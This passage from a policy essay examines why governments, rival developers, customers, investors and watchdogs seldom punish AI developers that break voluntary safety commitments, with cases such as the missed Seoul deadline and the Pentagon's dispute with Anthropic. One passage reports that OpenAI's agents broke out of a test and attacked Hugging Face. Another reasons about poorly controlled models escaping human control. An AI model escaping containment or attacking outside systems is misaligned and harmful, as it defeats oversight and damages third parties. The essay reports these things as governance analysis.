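A government with a large market can set conditions on access to it. An American or Chinese developer that wants European customers, for example, has to meet EU rules. Such a government could refuse to buy from a developer that broke its word, or restrict the product until the developer ran the promised tests. But its own businesses would then have to manage without the product while competitors abroad kept using it, and the developer's home government might retaliate. Enforcement also takes skilled staff. *Global AI Governance*,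 by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, reported that the EU's new AI Office had a budget of €46.5 million, while Britain had earmarked the equivalent of €116 million for its AI Safety Institute.

Governments that supply chips or chipmaking machines could do more damage. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. The United States has already used export controls to limit China's access to such chips. But export controls would be a slow and poorly targeted response to one developer's broken promise, because chips already installed in data centres would keep working, and Taiwanese factories sell to chip designers such as Nvidia, which supply the whole industry. The supplier would also lose export revenue. Taiwan would be confronting a company from the country it relies on most for its defence, which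 it seems unlikely to do over a missing safety report.

A government that hosts data centres, or whose state funds invest in developers, could delay permits, limit electricity or refuse further investment. It has the most leverage before the developer builds anything, because the developer still needs its approval, but that is also when the developer can most easily choose another country. Once the data centre exists, the developer has more to lose by leaving, but the host has jobs and tax revenue to protect. The host may also have competed hard for the investment and not want to deter future investors.

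Hacker and colleagues argue that countries without large developers of their own have more power than it seems. They call these countries deployer states, because local businesses there adapt foreign models for use in products. A hospital software company in Lisbon, for example, can't easily escape Portuguese law, and Portugal can fine it without foreign help. Because there are many such companies, they are less likely than a few giants to lobby together for leniency. Those that follow the rules also have a reason to report competitors that don't. They would also prefer that the developers supplying them test models properly and share the liability when something goes wrong.

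The argument works best for harms that arise from using a model, but most of the Seoul promises are about something else. If a developer skips its tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, fining a hospital software company that uses the model punishes a business that made no promise and could not have run the tests. Hacker and colleagues accept that some risks can be addressed only by regulating the developer, and that only a handful of governments can enforce their rules on large foreign companies without help. They propose that other governments form coalitions in international technical standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. The EU's AI Act gives these standards some force, because it presumes that a company following recognised ones complies with the act.

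Alais (2026), a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, also recommends standards, but as a way for countries in a weak position to gain influence. He compares countries that depend on foreign digital infrastructure to tenants on someone else's land, who arrive to find the rules already written. Ninety-four countries have national AI strategies, he notes, and most drew them up without meaningful input from standards bodies. Like Hacker and colleagues, he sees standards as a source of influence that these governments have not used. But standards shape future rules and take a long time to negotiate, so they give a government little to use against a developer that has recently broken a promise.

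### The missed Seoul deadline

Signatories to the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. This deadline was an easy test of whether governments would respond to a breach, because anybody could check whether a signatory had published a framework, and the date left little room for interpretation.

Many of the companies acted on their commitments around the time of the summit. According to Wildeford, who was in Paris at the time, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 released frameworks, Google DeepMind updated its existing one, and OpenAI reported on its progress. He took the announcements as a sign that the industry was serious about its commitments. They at least suggest that a deadline and a public event can get companies to publish, even without a penalty. But writing a framework was one of the easiest things the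 companies had promised to do, so the objection that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made about treaties applies here too.

Other signatories had no framework when the deadline passed. Neither Britain nor South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, is known to have publicly reprimanded or penalized them. The two governments may have complained in private, but other signatories would get no warning from a private complaint.

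Both hosts had little power to enforce the commitments and some reasons not to criticize companies publicly. Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company, already had a framework, and the other original signatories were based outside Britain. The British AI Safety Institute also depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. South Korea was the home government of two signatories, Naver and Samsung Electronics, and had no comparable authority over the other fourteen. Each host had also presented the commitments as an achievement of its summit, and naming the companies that had failed to keep them would have made that achievement look smaller.

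It was also unclear who was responsible for objecting. The two hosts had announced the promises, France was hosting the summit that set the deadline, and the home governments had the legal power. Each could reasonably leave the task to another, as second-order free riding predicts. Governments may also have preferred a reminder to a rebuke because a late framework is still useful, but they could have given that reminder with almost no effort by publicly listing which developers had published frameworks and which had not.

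### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A year later the American government showed how quickly it could punish a developer. It punished Anthropic, which had broken no safety promise, after the company refused to give up two safety restrictions.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude.

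In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

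Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Some agencies cut off access that day.

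Hegseth's order to contractors resembles the metanorm in Axelrod's second game, in which players punish those who fail to punish. Contractors with no quarrel with Anthropic had to stop dealing with it or lose their military business, which the court called a secondary boycott. In immediate response, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A government can evidently overcome free-riding among a developer's customers when it wants to.

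#### The two accounts

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful uses of a tool are acceptable. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it for permission in real time if they needed an exception to its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic had told the department before the ban that it did not object to that use.

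Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the more general case for the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. This is a serious argument for buying from another supplier, but a weaker one for forbidding a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

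#### The rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. The company won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". The government's conduct did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. Lin noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here", and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

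The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. This law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought that Anthropic could build restrictions into Claude during training, even if it could not touch the model afterwards. It saw no need to find a bad motive, because the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as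 quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

As a result, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts, while the government-wide ban and the wider boycott remain blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases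 since 2018.

Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism had prompted the Pentagon to act, whereas the appeals court thought it was the company's refusal of a contract term. The appeals court's view is more worrying for a developer deciding whether to keep a safety restriction, because it makes the restriction itself a lawful ground for exclusion. Lin's ruling protects a company that argues publicly for its restrictions, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to keep a supplier whose limits it dislikes, so the company could still lose the contract.

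#### What the punishment cost

Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). This suggests that a leading developer with many customers can lose a large one, even the Pentagon, without being crippled. It doesn't show that a developer could survive the full measures, because the California injunction had blocked the broadest ones after a month.

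The government could also replace Anthropic easily. Other major developers had already accepted "any lawful use", according to Alais, and the Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI within hours of blacklisting Anthropic. Alais describes the safeguards in that deal as apparently similar to Anthropic's. If they were, it is harder to believe that the government found the limits themselves intolerable. Amodei disagreed with the comparison and called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

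In the race model, a developer that keeps its pledge is threatened only by rivals that cheat. But Anthropic lost business to a rival because its own government objected to a limit the company had kept. The next developer to negotiate with the Pentagon therefore has a reason to promise less, or to word its limits so loosely that it never has to refuse a request.

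## Why do rival developers, customers and investors seldom punish a broken commitment?

Rival developers, customers and investors can punish a developer for breaking a commitment without having to pass a law or quarrel with an ally, as a government might. They seldom do, because most of them earn more by ignoring the breach, and a rival may earn even more by breaking the same commitment.

### What a rival gains and loses by criticising

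Rival developers have better reasons than most bystanders to speak up about a broken commitment. Their staff understand which tests the other company skipped, and customers who care about safety may switch to the company that speaks up. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) describes a possible "trust premium" that can help companies known for safety win customers, partners and staff. But a company that criticizes a rival also draws attention to its own record, and outsiders may suspect that it only wants to damage a competitor.

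Both problems came up in July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report on its safety tests. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of documentation "reckless". Barak said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, and Marks acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own release practices. That April, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model.

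In August xAI published a safety report on Grok 4 and a fuller safety framework. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, says the February draft of the framework was mostly placeholders and the August version was six months late. The criticism may have led xAI to publish both documents sooner, but the framework was already overdue, and xAI had been condemned much more widely for Grok's antisemitic posts that July.

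The new framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which was within the limit. The researchers' criticism may have helped get documents published, but it did not make xAI hold back a model that exceeded the company's own limit.

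Barak and Marks were also speaking for themselves. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have made an official complaint about the missing report or otherwise sanctioned xAI over it. Employees have criticized other rival developers too. Noam Brown of OpenAI, for example, has publicly faulted Anthropic's evidence that a model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. But a post by an employee does very little harm to the company it criticizes.

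### Why rivals cannot easily punish together

Several rivals acting together could do much more damage, for instance by agreeing to deny an offender computing capacity, software or joint research until it ran the tests it had promised. In the United States, such an agreement might break the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

A company may generally decide on its own whom to deal with. When competitors agree not to deal with another firm, lawyers call it a group boycott. American courts condemn some group boycotts without weighing the reasons for them, chiefly when the boycotters have market power or control something the target needs to compete. In other cases, courts weigh the harm to competition against any benefits.

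A good cause is therefore a weak defence in antitrust law. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The designers said copying was wrong, but the court would not let them run a private system for punishing it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding would protect the public from unsafe buildings.

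Expelling a developer from a joint body is less legally risky. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the court declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or that firms needed to belong to it. An AI industry body would be at greater legal risk if it controlled something every developer needed, such as early warnings about security flaws.

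These rules became a practical problem in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down. He asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

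The lawsuit is about a slowdown rather than a punishment. But a pact to slow down would need a way to respond to members that cheated, and jointly refusing to do business with them would create a second antitrust problem.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*), meaning that the largest developers would use it to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

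Kanter's point is easier to accept for sharing information than for joint sanctions. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. Developers could probably warn one another about a dangerous flaw on the same basis. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, and advises companies to consider whether their cooperation would exclude anyone. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, adds in *AI Pacing Agreements* that the statutory protection for joint research only partly covers such agreements.

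Competition law cannot explain most of the silence. A developer acting alone may criticise a rival's broken promise or stop working with that rival, and developers may generally lobby the government together. Public examples of developers doing any of this to one another over a broken safety promise are rare.

### Following a rival down

When a rival breaks a commitment, a developer often gains more by relaxing its own standards than by criticising the rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends 20 a year on safeguards. A rival drops its safeguards, releases models sooner and takes 10 a year of the developer's sales. Criticising the rival wins the developer new customers worth 2, brings scrutiny that costs it 3, and has a one-in-ten chance of making the rival restore its safeguards, which would return the 10 in sales. On average the developer gains nothing (2 + 1 − 3 =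 0). If it drops its own safeguards instead, it saves 20 and may recover the lost sales. If it recovers all of them, it comes out ahead unless the damage to its reputation costs it at least 30.

Some developers have reserved the right, in their published policies, to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline that includes models competitors have already released. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them used or hinted at this comparison. Marginal risk can also be measured against other baselines, such as a world without AI or the models of two years ago.

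| Developer | How competitors' models could affect its safeguards, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk; it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that another developer had a system with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards |
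| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security levels if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | It treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered how much a model added to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | It considered how much a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

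The last three can have an effect without anyone deciding to lower a safeguard. Read literally, Meta's definition means that once one company has released a model that can help cause a certain catastrophe, no later model with the same ability counts as critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared in April 2025. The conditions would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards nearly to the level of a careless rival's.

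A sensible argument for such clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from one model, keeping strict safeguards on another may achieve little, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, but doubt that a developer could show that the argument's premises hold.

Before responding to a rival's broken commitment, a developer would have to know that the rival's model was as dangerous as its own, which is hard when developers struggle to assess even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. The developer would also have to know that the rival's safeguards were weaker, but companies keep some safeguards secret and a model's behaviour may not reveal them. Commercial pressure makes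 it tempting to overestimate the danger of the rival's model and underestimate the rival's safeguards.

Even with perfect information, relaxing would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more harmful in combination. The risk of accidents also rises with a second unsafe model. If both models give dangerous health advice, more people will be exposed to it than if only one does. And if one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models will escape is almost 2%, or more if they help each other.

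The clauses could also lower standards across the industry. One defector might prompt several competitors to relax their standards at once, or each might accept an increase in risk that looks small by itself. If ten developers each added half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, together they would add about five percentage points.

A rival that responds by relaxing its own safeguards does punish the original offender slightly, because the offender loses the lead it gained by cheating, as it does in the race model when its rival also works unsafely. But most of the harm falls on the public, which did nothing wrong. The rival also takes a legal risk, because it showed that it foresaw the danger when it adopted the safeguard, and so would find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

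No developer is publicly known to have invoked one of these clauses, so they show only what developers wanted to be able to do. The temptation to invoke them may be growing, however. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began rewriting its framework and introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A competitor that skipped such monitoring could use that computing capacity for something else.

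### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy entirely, rather than adding an escape clause. The company had previously said that its system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment. It took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military uses of Claude, but the company did not list that dispute among its reasons for the change.

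Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Second, the US government had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety rules. Third, Anthropic could not meet some of the requirements for more powerful models by itself. For example, the research organisation RAND had described the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

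Anthropic also argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes this passage and acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore responding to breaches and careless conduct that it expected, rather than to any it could name.

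Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a significant lead over everybody else and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its leading competitors can make that argument and Anthropic has yet to match their safeguards. It makes no firm promise to delay if close rivals have weak safeguards, which it considers the likely case, though since April it has said that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

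Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also published by GovAI, describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might lower if others had weaker ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave the further reason that staff come under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it would force the company to stop (quoted by Gallagher). He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression, although it had always been free to revise the policy.

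Williams and Freund's most serious objection is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, doing so would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. They doubt that admitting to a high risk in a report will cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They add that if collective action is really the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

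They are still favourable overall, because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and prefer honesty to a promise the company would not keep. They also credit it for keeping its existing safeguards, publishing regular risk reports and promising a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at similar cost. Gallagher is harsher but similarly concludes that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone.

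Both assessments probably underrate how useful the old promise was to third parties. They could watch for a fairly clear event, the release of a dangerous model without the required safeguards, although the escape clause offered Anthropic a way out. Under the new policy, a third party who wants to object has to argue about whether Anthropic has a "significant lead" or whether an argument is "strong". And because Anthropic announced the change and gave reasons, the Seoul text allowed the revision, so there was no breach to punish.

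### Suppliers and customers

Chip makers and cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity, could slow a developer more than almost anyone else. None is publicly known to have done so over a broken safety commitment, and no known supply contract makes deliveries depend on a developer following its safety framework.

The obvious reason is that suppliers would lose revenue. The companies that train the largest models are among the biggest buyers of chips and computing capacity, and a supplier that cut one off would lose the sale to a competitor. Suppliers also own parts of their customers. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia up to $10 billion. If either supplier slowed Anthropic down, it would lose sales and reduce the value of its investment.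 Google supplies Anthropic, owns shares in it and also competes with it, so if it refused to serve Anthropic on safety grounds, many people would assume that it was trying to get rid of a competitor.

A cloud provider that rents machines to an AI developer does not normally see which safety tests the developer has run on them. Providers can drop a customer quickly when they want to. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying that Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. But Parler was a small customer, anyone could read its posts, and the attack on the US Capitol had just put Amazon under intense public pressure.

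Business customers have less power individually, but together they provide much of a developer's income. According to *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* (Loupia, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that customers will not buy unsafe products. This is plausible when a product leaks a customer's data or gives its staff wrong answers, but much less so when the danger falls on other people. Switching developers is also a deterrent, since a bank, for example, would have to rebuild and retest its own software.

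The American military's purchases are consistent with the view that customers seldom punish a broken commitment. On 14 July 2025, five days after xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, the Pentagon announced an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Customers are more attentive when their own business is at stake, as Anthropic's customers were when the government told military contractors to stop dealing with the company.

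A large customer could write a safety promise into its contract, with a right to cancel if the developer broke it. The customer would then not have to decide after each breach whether to start a dispute, and the developer would know the penalty in advance. Judging compliance would be difficult, but there is a precedent for letting outsiders settle a technical question worth a great deal of money. Under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, on which some of Microsoft's rights depended. No publicly known contract uses such a panel to enforce a safety framework.

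### Investors and insurers

An investor that punishes a developer pays part of the penalty itself. Suppose a fund owns 5% of a developer worth $800 billion, and the fund publicly condemns a breach, lowering the share price by 1%. The fund loses $400 million. Selling the shares quietly might cost it less, but somebody else would buy them and the developer might hardly notice.

Large funds that invest across the whole economy still have a reason to act, because a disaster would damage their other investments. If a fund with $1 trillion believed that the breach added a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing half its portfolio, stopping the breach would be worth $50 million, far less than the $400 million cost of condemning the developer. If the added chance were 1 in 1,000, stopping the breach would be worth $500 million, so condemning the developer would be worthwhile if it had more than an 80% chance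 of working. Nobody can estimate the added risk precisely enough to know which figure is right, and the developer has most of the relevant information.

Private investors in new models may push developers to abandon commitments. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that those who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. They also predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Anthropic's revision fits the prediction, though its stated reasons concern competitors and regulation, not investor demands. Investors still bought shares when the company listed nine months after dropping its promise to pause. The listing is weak evidence of how investors would treat an actual breach, and many of them presumably bought for reasons unrelated to the policy.

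Shareholders of listed companies can also propose resolutions and vote against directors. At Alphabet, which owns Google, and at Meta, the founders hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can embarrass management but cannot outvote the founders. Investors have proposed resolutions about AI and misinformation at both companies. There is no clear public example of an investor proposing a resolution or selling its stake because a company broke a commitment to test a model or publish a safety report.

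Insurers have the most direct financial interest in careful behaviour, because they pay for accidents. They could charge a careless developer more or refuse to insure it. But they normally set prices from records of past losses, and hardly any exist for the worst dangers of AI. A single faulty model could also cause thousands of claims at once.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from business policies. Such an exclusion affects careful and careless developers alike, so it does not punish a broken commitment. An insurer could instead require a developer to follow its published safety framework as a condition of cover, and refuse to pay if a skipped test contributed to the loss. No policy with such a condition is publicly known.

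## What happens when watchdogs, evaluators and employees expose a breach?

An insurer or customer can respond to a skipped safety test only if someone reveals that the developer skipped it. This might be a researcher who compares companies' documents with their promises, a campaigner, a journalist, an outside evaluator or one of the developer's employees. Few of them can fine a company or cancel a large contract. The information they supply will change the developer's conduct only if five things happen in sequence.

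| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices what the developer did or left undone | The promise concerns internal work that outsiders never see |
| Attribute | Someone shows that the conduct fell short of a particular promise | The wording is vague, or the developer revised the promise first |
| Publicise | The finding reaches people the developer depends on | The person who knows is afraid of losing a job or access to the model |
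| Draw a reaction | Someone with leverage makes the developer lose something | Those with leverage have their own reasons not to use it |
| Raise the expected cost of the next breach | The developer expects the same loss if it does it again | The developer hides more or promises less |

If each step had a 70% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the whole sequence would succeed about one time in six. The 70% is an invented figure, used for illustration. A watchdog has little control over the last two steps, so it can do its own work well without changing the outcome.

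The last step can also fail after a successful scandal. Suppose a developer expects outsiders to discover half of its breaches, and it loses 10 units from each discovery. Its expected loss per breach is then 5. If the public becomes less forgiving and the loss from each discovery doubles to 20, the expected loss rises to 10. But the developer can bring it back to 5 by tightening its confidentiality rules until outsiders discover only a quarter of its breaches, which may be cheaper than running the tests it promised.

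### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the text described, and 0 otherwise.

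The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of them scored zero on it.

A zero means the search found no adequate public evidence, not that it found a breach. The companies promised to protect their weights from theft, but not to publish how they do it. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero, and it may have a sensible reason for its silence, since describing its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also excluded leaks and press reports, so companies largely determined their own scores by deciding what to publish.

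Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments in which the companies promised to publish information, so a zero there is much stronger evidence of a breach than a zero on any of the others. Even OpenAI received zeros for reporting its main model's limitations and suitable uses. The researchers might still have missed a document, because companies often remove old pages or make them hard to find.

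A high score can be equally misleading. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-made images and sound, partly because those that made no image or sound models got full scores. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Judging whether companies had kept their commitments was hard even for people who had studied the text closely. Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator separately and disagreed on almost a quarter of them before the whole team settled the final scores. They blamed vague wording and differences in how much detail the companies published. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, made a similar complaint in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The companies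 had promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, but the wording is so loose that a scheme excluding many problems with the models themselves arguably complies.

### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its stated aim for the index is "creating reputational pressure". Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results without revealing individual grades.

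Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The experts were judging safety practices in general, so a poor grade does not mean that a company broke a commitment. Their most relevant complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. The experts described this as moving the goalposts, though an announced change, like Anthropic's in February, is a revision rather than a breach.

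Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* included a reply from only one company, Mistral. It argued that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Mistral said its business customers decide how to deploy its models and can add their own safety controls. It also warned against letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everybody else. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek had not answered the institute's survey.

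Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. This is a fair reason to discount the letter grades, which depend on judgement, but it matters less for the claim about pause promises, because anyone can check that claim by comparing the old and new policies.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them had taken part after showing almost no interest at first. But answering a survey is easier than keeping a promise to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, only one of the eight companies it had also graded in December 2025 improved its grade, while four got worse and three stayed the same. The pressure could still have helped if the four would otherwise have fallen further, but the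 index has no comparison group to test this.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro from release to reply

The case of Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 is easier to follow through the five steps because the complaint was about a public document and Google responded.

Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report on safety tests for each significant new release. In Seoul it had also promised to explain how outsiders, such as governments, are involved in assessing its models. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report. According to TIME, Google said the model beat its competitors by "meaningful margins", which made it hard to argue that the model was too weak to be covered by the White House commitment.

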